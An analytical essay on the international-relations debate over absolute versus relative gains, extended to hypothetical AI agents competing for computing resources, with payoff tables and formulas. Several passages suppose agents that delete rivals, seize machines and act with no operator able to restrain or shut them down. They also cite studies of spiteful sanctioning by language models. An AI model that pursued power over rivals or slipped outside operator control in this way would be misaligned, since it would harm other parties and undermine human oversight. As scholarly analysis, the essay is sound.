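# Relative and absolute gains: when artificial agents would care about their power compared with rivals

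## The dispute between neorealists and neoliberal institutionalists

Absolute and relative gains are two ways of judging a deal. Suppose two artificial agents, A and B, each hold 1 unit of a resource both can use, such as computing power. (An artificial agent is an AI system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it is disposed to pursue.) A deal would leave A with 3 units and B with 6. If A refuses, both stay at 1. Should A accept?

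A's absolute gain is how much better off the deal makes it, regardless of what B receives. A gains 2 units, which triples its holdings. A's relative gain is its gain compared with B's, and here A does badly because B gains 5. The two agents start level, but B ends with twice as much as A. If A cares only about what it can do with its own units, it should sign. But if A has reason to worry about what B might do to it with 6 units, it may be safer to refuse the deal and stay level with B, even though it would be poorer.

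Scholars of international relations argued over this choice through the 1980s and into the 1990s, with states in the place of A and B. Neorealists hold that states judge a deal partly by who gains more from it. Neoliberal institutionalists hold that states mostly ask whether they themselves gain, and that the hard part is trusting the other side to keep its word. Both schools start from anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of an authority able to enforce agreements and protect the parties, rather than disorder. Oye (1985) wrote in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that among nations "no central authority imposes limits on the pursuit of sovereign interests", so no state can guarantee that it will keep a promise.

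A government enforces its citizens' contracts and protects them from one another, but nobody does either for states. Much of the dispute is about whether the lack of enforcement or the lack of protection matters more.

### "Who will gain more?"

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the best-known statement of the neorealist position. It explains the behaviour of states by the structure of the system they live in, and gives little weight to the character of their leaders or peoples. Waltz argued that security comes first under anarchy, because only a state sure of its survival can safely pursue anything else. When insecure states see a chance of mutual profit, they must therefore "ask not 'Will both of us gain?' but 'Who will gain more?'" In Waltz's example, a gain is split two to one, and the state with the larger share may spend the extra on a policy meant to damage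 or destroy the other. Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) later used the quoted passage to argue against the institutionalists.

Two states with no present quarrel can still fail to cooperate. Waltz attributed this to each state's uncertainty about what the other will intend later. The Open University's teaching text *Relative gains* quotes him as saying that even large absolute gains for both sides will not bring them to cooperate while each fears how the other will use its new strength. The text also raises a separate worry, that a state which relies on a partner more than the partner relies on it gives that partner leverage. China and the United States have both long had this concern about access to oil.

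### Cooperation through repetition and institutions

The institutionalists' answer starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who would both profit from cooperating each have a reason not to. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, tells the usual story. A prosecutor questions two partners in crime separately. If both stay silent, each serves thirty days. If both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves five years. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the partner) and confessing as defecting. With higher numbers for better outcomes, and the first prisoner's payoff given first in each cell, the game looks like this:

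| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each prisoner does better by defecting (confessing), whatever the other does. He gets 4 instead of 3 if his partner stays silent, and 2 instead of 1 if his partner confesses. So both defect and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each by staying silent. The definition of the game also requires mutual cooperation to give each player more than taking turns at exploiting each other, which here would average 2.5.

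In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked what changes when the same players meet repeatedly. A player who defects in one period may be punished for it in a later one. How much later payoffs matter to an agent depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next period's payoff compared with this period's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 now if it comes next period and 8.1 if it comes the period after.

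Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. With the payoffs in the table, a player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A player who defects gets 4 once and 2 in every later period, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ, the weight a player gives the next period relative to this one, is 1/2 or more. Two egoists who are this patient can therefore keep a bargain going with nobody to enforce it, provided they don't both know which round will be the last. In a known last round, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both do better by defecting, and this removes the reason to cooperate in the round before.

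Axelrod also ran tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated game against one another. The winner, tit for tat, cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. It never outscored its opponent in a match, but it won on total points because so many of its matches went well for both players. This clearly shows that a player can do well by caring only about its own score. But the scoring already presupposed that absolute gains were what mattered, and no program could use its points to eliminate a rival.

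Keohane applied the argument to states. Critics had long accused institutionalists of tacitly assuming idealistic views of human motives, so he adopted the realists' own assumption that states are rational egoists and tried to show that the realists' pessimism did not follow from it. In his example, the two prisoners belong to the Mafia and confessing would get a prisoner killed, so each does better to stay silent. Their motives are still selfish, but they belong to an organisation that will outlast the interrogation.

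Keohane accepted that international institutions cannot force states to comply. He wrote about "regimes", the principles, rules and procedures around which states' expectations settle in an area such as trade, and he conceded that states often bend or break them. Regimes help because they spread information and make agreements easier to reach and riskier to break. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty on trade, a country that gave one partner a forbidden preference broke a rule, which justified retaliation and cast doubt on its conduct in many other matters. The regime thus turned a single round of the prisoner's dilemma into a repeated game. Keohane concluded that properly designed institutions "can help egoists to cooperate", even with no dominant power to lead them.

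He explains why egoists need the help of regimes with an example based on the work of the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. Stopping the soot would cost the factory $10,000, while drying the clothes indoors would cost the laundry $20,000. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it an amount between those two figures to stop, and both gain. Coase's reasoning requires settled legal liability, full information and costless bargaining. World politics has none of these, and regimes are rough substitutes for them.

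Coase's bargain is as efficient at $10,100 as at $19,900, so who gets the difference doesn't matter for efficiency. It also matters little in Keohane's account of why states join regimes, in which each state has calculated that it will be at least as well off inside as outside, though others may benefit more. By that test, A should take its 3 units. Keohane did allow an exception for governments that want "positional goods" such as high status, which a government can have only by ranking above others. Such governments may turn down a profitable deal because it helps others more.

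### Cheating is not the only obstacle

Realists regarded the exception as the normal case. Grieco replied that the institutionalists had misread anarchy, and so had not really borrowed the realists' assumptions. An egoist in Keohane's sense judges outcomes by its own welfare and ignores everyone else's. Realists had never thought that a state could safely do that. Axelrod and Keohane took anarchy to mean that nobody enforces promises, which makes cheating the problem. Repetition and monitoring are good remedies for cheating. But if anarchy also means that nobody protects the parties, then a partner that keeps every promise can still become dangerous through its gains from cooperation.

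If the transfer in the deal between A and B happened automatically, neither agent could cheat. That would remove everything the institutionalists worried about, but A would still face a neighbour with twice its resources.

Grieco wrote that the fundamental goal of states in any relationship is "to prevent others from ..." (quoted in Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism*, 1992). In his view, a state that expects its partners to gain more than it does will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its part in it, even if that means giving up large absolute gains. He put this sensitivity into a formula in which the gap between the partners' gains always has a weight above zero, even between allies.

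Grieco thought all states fear that others will pull ahead and grow strong at their expense, and he called them "defensive positionalists". He allowed that some states may want the top rank, but he rejected some contemporaries' reading of his argument as a claim that states are envious or want to be first. If A is a defensive positionalist, it does not object to B's being rich and would happily sign a deal that gave each of them 6.

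Grieco looked for evidence in economic dealings among friendly, wealthy countries, where institutionalism should do best. He cited studies suggesting that Europe's attempt at monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought that West Germany was gaining too much and that they were carrying too much of the burden. Norway opposed a Scandinavian trade arrangement for years, and accepted it when it became less worried about getting a fair share of the gains compared with Sweden. These cases suggest that states can worry about relative gains even when dealing with friends and outside military affairs. But in each case a state complained, so the cases are little help in judging how often states accept lopsided deals without objecting.

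Lieshout pointed out that Grieco's rule compares the two sides' gains but leaves out what happens to a state that refuses. A state may hate that its ally will gain far more from an alliance, yet still join because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. A's choice also depends on what happens if it refuses. In the deal as described, A would keep what it already has, but if a third agent were about to seize A's single unit, 3 and 6 would be much more attractive.

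### From whether to when

By the end of the 1980s the two schools were close to a stalemate, each deriving its conclusions from its own assumption about what states want. Anarchy could not settle the dispute because it is always present, so it cannot by itself explain why states cooperate on one occasion and refuse on another. As Oye observed, arms races, arms control, trade wars and tariff truces have all taken place under anarchy.

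Two papers from 1991 shifted the question from whether states care about relative gains by nature to when that concern matters. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern to the constraints that states face, using a single model that includes many of the differences between the schools as special cases. Duncan Snidal asked how the concern's effect on cooperation depends on the situation, including the number of states involved.

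Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, explains the shift with a comparison from economics. A monopolist and a firm with many competitors behave differently, but economists assume that both want profit and explain the difference by the markets they face. By the same reasoning, a state's attention to relative gains needs an explanation, and an analyst who assumes that the state prefers relative gains has not given one.

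Miller is impatient with the whole debate and argues that all gains are relative, since any good worth fighting over has to be divided, and more for one side is less for the other. That is true of how the gains are divided. The deal between A and B raises their joint holdings from 2 units to 9, and each of the 7 extra units can go to only one of them. But A can choose only between this division and no deal, and both agents hold more with the deal. Whether A should mind the split depends on what B can do with its larger share.

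### Artificial agents in the place of states

Applying this dispute to artificial agents requires some assumptions that scholars of states seldom had to spell out. One is that the agents have goals, meaning that they are disposed to bring about some outcomes rather than others. They need not have feelings or consciousness. But without goals there are no gains, absolute or relative, and a system with no disposition towards anything beyond its next answer has no stake in whether it holds 3 units or 1.

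The agents must also be able to harm one another, for instance by deleting a rival or taking the machines it runs on. If B could never affect A or anything A wants, A would have no reason to care about B's 6 units. This assumption also weakens Axelrod's argument, because repeated play requires both players to survive to the next round. Miller points out that the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma once one side can eliminate the other.

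Finally, the agents must have no protector. This condition is the furthest from present circumstances, in which companies own the hardware and can restrain or switch off what runs on it. If A could rely on an operator to stop B from ever attacking, it could take the 3 units without worrying about B's gains, much as a citizen with reliable police protection need not fear a rich neighbour. Anarchy among artificial agents is an assumption, made to ask how they would treat one another's gains without such an operator.

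Even if all of this is granted, the two cases differ in that Waltz could assume that states want to survive. An artificial agent may want to survive only as a means to something else, or may not care whether it does, so A's answer to the offer of 3 and 6 depends first on what A is disposed to pursue.

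## What it means for an agent to care about relative gains

Suppose A turns down a deal that would give it 3 units and B 6. We can learn little about A from the refusal alone, because different dispositions could produce it. A may count falling behind B as a loss in itself. It may not care how it ranks against B, but expect B to use the extra units against it. Or training may have left A with a habit of refusing offers that give the other side more, with no goal or forecast behind it.

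### Reasons for the same refusal

An agent has a terminal concern for relative gains if it values its position relative to rivals as an end in itself. Tyssedal (2024), in *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation*, models an extreme version in which players always prefer the higher position and consider absolute gains only when choosing between outcomes that leave them equally placed. Such an agent would rather have 1 unit when its rival has 1 than 1,000,000 when its rival has 1,000,001. An agent with a milder terminal concern could trade some position for more resources.

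An agent's concern for relative gains is instrumental when it cares about its position only because that position affects something else it wants. Suppose A wants to finish a long computation, and B could use 6 units to seize the machines running it. A then has a reason to refuse a deal that gives B those units. In Powell's 1991 model, a concern of this sort arises because one state might use force against another.

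An instrumental concern can also turn into a terminal one. Tyssedal suggests that this happened to humans because status brought our ancestors food, power and mates so reliably that evolution favoured people who cared about status for its own sake. So even if we knew a concern began as a means to something else, we would still have to ask what the agent does once the concern no longer serves that purpose.

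An agent can be trained to respond to relative gains without having a goal or making a forecast. The strategy tit for tat, for instance, defects after the other player defects, but it involves no desire for revenge and no prediction. Similarly, a language model might have learned to refuse any offer that shows a larger number next to the other party's name than next to its own.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives a possible example. Language models played a game in groups of four. Each participant received 20 tokens a round, chose how many to put in a shared pot, and could then pay to sanction the others. Models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters tended to sanction the participants who had contributed more. Where this pattern was strongest, it was already present in round 1, before anyone had imposed a sanction, so it was not retaliation. The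 models were also not targeting whoever was ahead, since high contributors end a round with fewer tokens than the rest. It is hard to think of a goal that this behaviour would serve, though a small model that had misunderstood the rules might do the same.

### Tests that separate them

Suppose B can use its units only for a task that cannot affect A, and A knows this. A should now sign if its concern was instrumental, but it would still refuse if its concern was terminal, because B would still end up with twice as much.

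Another test is a last encounter that nobody observes. A and B will never affect each other again, and A can give up 1 unit of its holdings to destroy 3 of B's. If A cares about relative position only as a means to other ends, it keeps its unit, because B's holdings can no longer harm it. If A cares about relative position for its own sake, it may make the trade. It would lose 1 unit but gain 2 relative to B, which is worthwhile if it values a unit of relative position at more than half a unit of its own holdings.

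In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) had each participant make a single choice about an anonymous partner who could not respond. Each point the participant spent would take 3 points from the partner or add 3. The option to add points matters because in many earlier experiments people could only do harm or do nothing, and some may have done harm because it was the more interesting choice. In other experiments, people gave up nothing to do harm.

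Neither test can identify a trained disposition, because one could produce almost any result in either test. To expose one, an experimenter would keep the stakes the same and change the features that the response might depend on, for instance by describing B's gain in words instead of figures. Or the experimenter could remove the option to refuse and give A an easy, unfamiliar way of staying level with B. An agent that wants to stay level, or fears B, will use it, but a mere habit of refusing gives A no reason to. The distinction between a disposition and a preference is not sharp, and a disposition that led A to use every available way of staying level would in practice be a preference.

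| Test | Terminal concern | Instrumental concern | Trained disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| B can never use its units against A | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses if the offer resembles those in training |
| Last, unobserved encounter; 1 unit destroys 3 of B's | Pays, if position matters enough | Does not pay | Pays only if training rewarded something similar |
| Same deal and same threat, unfamiliar form | Refuses | Refuses | May accept |

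In the first test, accepting is better evidence than refusing, because an agent that accepts has at most a weak terminal concern for relative position, while one that refuses may just doubt that the lock will hold. Payment in the last encounter is also ambiguous, because the agent may think its rival deserves the loss. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people could spend their own money to cut someone else's bonus, with no material benefit to anyone. The experimenters designed the task so that people would pay mainly because they thought the target, who had looked up a language model's answer, had not earned the bonus. A clean test of concern for position therefore needs a rival that has done nothing wrong.

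Asking the agent about its preferences is a poor substitute for these tests. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the preferences that language models expressed with their choices in games, and found that the models pursued their own payoffs more than their expressed preferences predicted. Choices can also be misleading. In one of the games, drawing too heavily on a shared resource lowered the returns from it, so a model seeking only its own payoff could leave its partner with substantial earnings and look considerate.

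### Is an instrumental concern only a concern for absolute gains?

An agent with an instrumental concern refuses 3 and 6 because it expects to end up with less than 1 unit once B attacks. Its motive is therefore to maximise its own holdings over a longer period, not to gain relative to B. But that motive alone doesn't tell us what the agent will do, because A will refuse if B could easily attack and sign if B could not. An agent that looked only at the units on offer would sign in both cases, and one with a strong terminal concern would refuse in both. Anyone who wanted A to sign would need to know which kind of agent A was, because restraining B changes the decision only of an agent with an instrumental concern.

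Not every worry about the long run is a worry about a rival's power. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) criticized Grieco and Michael Mastanduno for counting any anxiety about unequal economic growth as evidence for their view. In Fearon's view, a government that fights over a trade deal because its high-technology firms need scale to prosper is bargaining for a better deal. It is worried about relative gains only if it fears that its partner will later use its advantage to coerce or extort it. By the same standard, A is bargaining if it holds out for 4 units because it has a use for 4, but it has an instrumental concern for relative gains if it objects to B getting 6 because B might seize A's machines.

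### Spite, envy, fairness and punishment

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as a terminal preference for frustrating what others want, at least under some conditions. Spite and the wish to be ahead lead to different choices when B's loss has no effect on anyone's position. If B wants to preserve an old archive that gives it no power, a spiteful agent might give up some of its own resources to delete the archive, but an agent that only wants to be ahead would gain nothing by it. A deal that gives A 6 units and B 3 is excellent for A if A wants to be ahead, but if A is thoroughly spiteful, B's gain is a drawback. People can want a lead without wanting to harm others. In the survey experiment reported in *Relative gains in the shadow of a trade war*, respondents wanted to gain more than a foreign trade partner when both were gaining,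 but that wish was offset when the partner was losing out.

Game theorists often use the word "spiteful" more loosely than Macé and colleagues do. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017) defines a spiteful player as one that maximises a weighted difference between its own profit and its competitors' profits. A player that puts no weight on its competitors' profits is selfish, and one that puts no weight on its own profit wants only to minimise theirs. Grieco's formula, which subtracts a weighted gap from a state's own payoff, can be rearranged into such a difference, so his fearful states would count as spiteful. Macé and colleagues' narrower definition is more useful here because it separates fear of a rival's strength from a wish to harm the rival.

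It is easy to design a test that fails to distinguish wanting a lead over a rival from wanting to hurt the rival. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had language models choose how to allocate points between themselves and a peer. The options in one table were (5, 7), (4, 1), (2, −2) and (−1, −6), with the model's own points first. A model that cares only about its own points takes the first option. A model that wants the largest possible lead takes the last, giving up 6 points to finish 5 ahead. But a model that wants only to hurt its peer also takes the last, so we can't infer which motive a model has from that choice.

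Envy is directed at those who have more. Hopkins, in *Cardinal Sins*, represents it as a loss that depends on the average spending of the people above, and treats attitudes towards the people below separately. An envious A would resent B's 6 units, but if A were already ahead, envy would give it no reason to widen its lead. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also cite psychologists' distinction between malicious envy, which motivates people to pull down the person they envy, and benign envy, which motivates them to improve themselves. Benign envy might lead A to work towards 6 units of its own, but not to refuse the deal.

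Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes, including those that favour oneself. If a deal gives A 6 and B 3, an inequity-averse A hesitates, while an A that wants to be ahead accepts at once. Without such an offer, the two motives are easy to confuse. When Tyssedal's players start level and either can veto the deal, they agree only to equal shares. This looks like fairness, though each player would gladly have taken a larger share.

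Punishment also involves harm, but Watson and colleagues distinguish it from spite by its purpose, which is to change the target's future behaviour. They illustrate this with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen some. Capuchin monkeys removed access when the partner had more, regardless of how the partner had got it. Watson and colleagues interpret the chimpanzees' behaviour as punishment and the capuchins' as spite. But envy would explain the capuchins' behaviour equally well, since they were reacting to the partner having more.

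A vengeful agent values harm to wrongdoers for its own sake, so it may accept a loss to punish them even in a last, unobserved encounter, where an agent that punishes only to deter has no reason to. Macé and colleagues cite evidence that people in economic games take revenge even on partners they know they will not meet again. One could distinguish vengefulness from concern for position by varying what B has done. A vengeful agent reacts only if B has done something wrong, whereas an agent that cares about position reacts to B's holdings even if B came by them honestly.

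Finally, A and B may want the same thing, such as the only machine of its kind. A then opposes B getting the machine because A would have to go without it. A second machine would end the conflict, unless A also cared about what B could do with its own.

### Difference, ratio, share and rank

An agent that cares about relative gains must compare its holdings with its rival's, and different ways of comparing them can give conflicting results. Suppose a deal takes A from 10 units to 20 and B from 5 to 14. A's lead grows from 5 units to 6, but the ratio of its holdings to B's falls from 2 to about 1.4.

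| Measure | Before (10 against 5) | After (20 against 14) | A's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 5 | 6 | Better |
| Ratio | 2 | 1.43 | Worse |
| Share of the total | 67% | 59% | Worse |
| Rank | First | First | Unchanged |

A would accept this deal if it cared only about the difference and reject it if it cared only about the ratio or the share. It would also accept if it cared about rank first and its own holdings second, like Tyssedal's players. The original deal of 3 and 6 is simpler because it leaves A worse placed on every measure. Rank and difference also lead to different choices in the table from *neuralFOMO*, where an agent that wants to be first, but otherwise wants points, takes (4, 1) over (−1, −6), even though the second outcome has the larger difference.

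The choice of measure seems to matter to people. Mulford and Berejikian (2002), in *Behavioural Decision Theory and the Gains Debate in International Politics*, found in two prisoner's dilemma experiments that the ratios between payoffs affected cooperation as much as the absolute differences did. If an agent cares about its relative position as a means to other goals, the right measure depends on how position affects those goals. For example, if B needs twice A's resources to overrun A, then A should watch the ratio of their resources, but if a single prize goes to the strongest agent, A should watch its rank.

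With two agents, ratio and share always move together. With more than two, an agent's share of total power doesn't show how the rest is divided among its rivals. Poulshock (2019) makes this point in *The Foundations of Political Realism* about the neorealist John Mearsheimer, who holds that states try to maximise their share of total power. A state with that aim would treat five rivals with 1 unit each the same as one rival with 5. If it had 5 units itself, its share would be one half in both cases, even though it would be five times as powerful as each rival in the first case and only equal to its rival in the second.

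Poulshock assumes that agents generally prefer five weak rivals to one strong one. His measure divides an agent's size, raised to a power, by the sum of the squares of all the agents' sizes. For state A, which has 5 units, that sum is 30 with five rivals of 1 unit each and 50 with one rival of 5 units, so A's score is two thirds higher when its rivals are divided. The preference is reasonable as long as the rivals stay divided. But five artificial agents that were copies of one system, with the same goal, might act together so readily that A would do better to count them as a single rival with 5 units.

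## How concern for relative gains blocks agreements

Grieco expressed his claim about states as a formula, and the same formula can describe artificial agents. If V is an agent's own payoff and W is its rival's, the agent's utility is

U = V − k(W − V)

The relative-gains weight, k, measures how much an agent cares about the gap between its own payoff and the other agent's. An agent with k = 0 cares only about its own payoff, like the egoist Keohane described. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco compared k to the "defense coefficient" in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which rises with a state's fear of another state and its belief that it must match the other's new weapons. An agent might have a high k because of its goals, the threat of attack or its training, but the payoff calculation is the same in each case.

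In the deal between A and B, A gains 2 units and B gains 5, so the deal is worth 2 − 3k to A, where k is the weight A puts on the gap between their gains. Refusing is worth 0, so A signs if k is below 2/3 and refuses if it is above. At k = 1 the deal is worth −1 to A, the same as a deal in which both agents lose a unit.

In general, an agent accepts a deal if V > k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the weight it puts on the gap between them. When both sides gain, the rival's gain must therefore be less than 1 + 1/k times the agent's own. An agent with k = 1 accepts as long as its rival gains less than twice as much as it does. With k = 4, the limit is 1.25 times as much.

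Under the formula, multiplying both sides' gains by the same number doesn't change A's decision. If A refuses 2 units when its rival B would get 5, it also refuses 2,000 when B would get 5,000, which is how Grieco's states can pass up large absolute gains. This is questionable, because with 2,000 units A might build defences good enough that it could stop worrying about B's lead.

### Why not divide the gains differently?

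If both agents gain the same amount, the gap is zero and k has no effect. A deal that gives each of them 3.5 units is worth 3.5 to A at any finite k. A would also accept less than half of the 7 units the deal creates, as long as it gets more than 7k/(1 + 2k), which is about 2.3 units at k = 1 and 3.1 at k = 4. So at k = 1, moving a little over a third of a unit from B to A would make the deal acceptable to A, and B would still gain more than 4.

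A concern for relative gains blocks a profitable deal only if the parties cannot change the split, which is a problem for Grieco's argument. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon argued that a relative-gains problem requires two conditions: the states cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative bargaining power, and they cannot credibly promise not to use an advantage for extortion later. He credited Snidal with pointing out that realists had not explained when the first condition would hold. Grieco replied that states do sometimes receive unequal gains and that it is implausible that they would routinely bargain such worries away, but Fearon regarded this reply as mere assertion.

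Fearon suggested two reasons the parties might fail to divide the gains. They may disagree about who should give way, in which case concern for relative gains blocks the agreement only because there is also a bargaining problem. Or they may be very averse to risk and unsure who will gain more, so that no division of the expected gains looks safe enough. Artificial agents could face either difficulty. Computing time is easy to divide, but if the deal were to share a discovery, A and B might be unable to predict which of them would make better use of it. Compensation might still save the agreement, depending on what the agents can transfer and promise.

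### Lieshout's objections to the coefficient

Grieco's verbal rule is that a state stays out of an agreement if its partners would gain more. Lieshout showed that this rule and the formula can give different answers. Suppose a state expects to gain 25 units and its partner 60, and k is 0.7. Under the verbal rule, the state should refuse. But the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state should cooperate. Grieco had introduced k to show how hard cooperation is, but in this case the formula makes cooperation easier than his verbal rule does.

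Lieshout thought this could happen when k was 1 or less, or when the gap was small. But the formula is more permissive than the verbal rule at every finite k. Even at k = 4, a state would accept 25 units when its partner got 31. The formula approaches the verbal rule as k grows without limit, and few of Grieco's readers can have thought he meant anything so extreme. Lieshout noted that Grieco's 1990 book softened the rule to say that a state refuses when gaps would "substantially favor partners". This version is closer to the formula.

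Lieshout proposed a function in which a state gives a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to its own payoff and the remaining weight to the difference between its payoff and its partner's. This is Grieco's formula on a different scale, with λ equal to 1/(1 + k), so A signs if λ is above 0.6, which is the same as k below 2/3. The only new case is λ = 0, where the agent cares only about the gap. More usefully, Lieshout let the weight vary, and he expected states to care more about gaps when they were similar in power and near each other.

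Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, asked how to interpret the formula. It could be a "reduced form", a summary of how states would behave in a fuller model that gives their reasons. Grieco seemed to believe instead that any state's utility must contain both terms. Powell replied that this may be true of a particular model without being true of all models. For an agent whose concern is instrumental, k is a reduced-form summary of what A expects B to do with its units, so it should fall if B loses the means to attack.

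### Cheating becomes more tempting

So far A and B have only had to decide whether to sign. If either of them can also cheat, k makes agreement harder in a second way, even when the gains are equal. Grieco's amended prisoner's dilemma shows how. Take the payoffs that Axelrod used in his tournaments: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a player who defects while the other cooperates and gets 0. Applying the formula to every cell gives:

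| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5k, 5 + 5k |
| **A defects** | 5 + 5k, −5k | 1, 1 |

The cells where the players do equally well are unchanged. Cheating now yields 5 + 5k, which is the 5 units plus k times the cheat's lead of 5 over the victim.

Suppose that both agents again answer any defection by defecting for ever. With δ as the discount factor, continued cooperation is still worth 3/(1 − δ), but cheating is now worth 5 + 5k + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

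δ ≥ (2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k)

| k | Payoff from cheating once | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 55 | 0.96 |

The threshold rises because the temptation to cheat grows with k, while the punishment stays at 2 in each later round, the difference between 3 and 1. But the threshold stays below 1 for any finite k, so sufficiently patient agents can still sustain cooperation.

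Busch and Reinhardt (1993), in *Nice Strategies in a World of Relative Gains*, tested a similar idea in a computer tournament of an amended prisoner's dilemma, varying the payoffs and the mix of strategies. Cooperation could emerge even under strong concern for relative gains (a high k), provided enough of the strategies retaliated. Busch and Reinhardt concluded that realists had overstated their case, but their result depends on retaliation still working when a player needs it.

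The calculation also depends on the formula rewarding states for getting ahead, which fits badly with Grieco's description of them as "defensive positionalists" who fear falling behind. The extra temptation to cheat comes entirely from that reward. If an agent cared only about gaps against it, cheating would be worth 5 and the threshold would stay at 0.50 however large k became, so the agent would have no extra reason to cheat. It might still refuse to make the first move without good evidence that its rival would cooperate, because it would have a lot to lose from being cheated.

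Patience also helps less when the gains from cooperation are unequal. Suppose that cooperating gives A 3 units a round and B 6, and that everything else about A's position is as before. At k = 0.5, A needs a δ of at least 0.92, compared with 0.69 when both get 3. Once k passes 2/3, A prefers mutual defection to cooperation on these terms, and no amount of patience or monitoring will change that.

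Fearon argued that although the relative-gains problem resembles a prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat can fail to solve it because cooperation today changes who will be stronger tomorrow. In the table, punishment always brings the cheat down to 1 a round. But if B's larger gains eventually let it ignore anything A does, A can no longer deter it by threatening punishment. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Miller makes a related complaint that the simple repeated game shows the long-run benefits of cooperation but cannot show what happens if gains later turn into an advantage over the other player.

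If the agents care only about the gap between their payoffs, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0 to each of them, and one agent's lead is exactly the other's loss. Open University's *China and the USA* describes this as a zero-sum relationship, in which states will agree only to changes that preserve their relative positions. Two such agents would be indifferent to a change of that kind. If they also gave any positive weight to absolute gains, they would both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

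### Adding more agents

All of this assumes that A has one rival. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, asked whether the problem remains when there are more. He accepted that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors, and that it gives a good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But he found that this concern matters much less if the underlying game, in absolute gains, is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still if there are more than two competitors.

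Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 4 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0. An egoist has no reason to cheat, since 4 is better than 3. Under Grieco's formula, the lone defector gets 3 + 3k, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once k is above 1/3. Yet at k = 1, cooperation requires a δ of only 0.40, about half what it required with Axelrod's payoffs.

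To see how the number of rivals matters, suppose A compares its gain with the average gain of all its rivals. A and B make the same deal as before, and A's other rivals gain nothing.

| Number of agents | Average gain of A's rivals | A's utility from the deal | A accepts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 − 3k | k is below 2/3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 − 0.5k | k is below 4 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 2 + 0.33k | always |
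| 5 | 1.25 | 2 + 0.75k | always |

With three agents, A falls behind B but pulls ahead of the bystander, which makes up for most of the loss. With four, A gains more than its rivals do on average, so caring about relative gains makes the deal more attractive to A. When there are more than two agents, even those that care only about relative position can reach an agreement, because two of them can both gain on a third.

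In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), a published exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal, Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof meant to show that his central result, that relative gains have less effect as the number of states rises, did not depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to.

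In the simple example above, at least, the limit on k depends heavily on how A compares itself with its rivals. If A adds up the gaps instead of averaging them, the limit with three agents is 2 instead of 4, and it still disappears with four. If A looks only at whichever rival gains most, the limit stays at 2/3 however many bystanders there are. A can also give some rivals more weight than others, and it accepts the agreement at any k if B gets at most two fifths of the weight. An agent with one dangerous neighbour and many harmless ones would probably give the dangerous one far more than two fifths.

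Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputed two other assumptions, arguing that states compare percentage gains rather than absolute amounts and that new states now come from the breakup of old ones. On these assumptions, relative-gains concerns can keep inhibiting cooperation under many conditions as the number of states rises.

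Splitting B in two shows why. Each half starts with 0.5 units and gains 2.5. Measured in units, A's average rival now gains 2.5 instead of 5, and the limit on k rises to 4. Measured in percentages, each half gains 500 per cent, as B did, while A gains 200 per cent, and the limit stays at 2/3. This matters for artificial agents because an AI system might be able to divide its resources among new copies of itself, and A would have no reason to feel safer if B did so.

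Having more agents might also help for a reason that doesn't depend on averages. Suppose B needs only one partner and will make the same deal with a third agent, C, if A refuses. Refusing then leaves A with no gain, while B still gets its 5. Even if A compares itself only with B, accepting is worth 2 − 3k and refusing is worth −5k, so A should accept at any k. This extends Lieshout's point about the alternative to a deal to a larger group. Fearon gives an example from the negotiations over the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty on the European Communities' common market. When talks with Britain stalled, the French and German leaders repeatedly raised the prospect of a free trade area between themselves.

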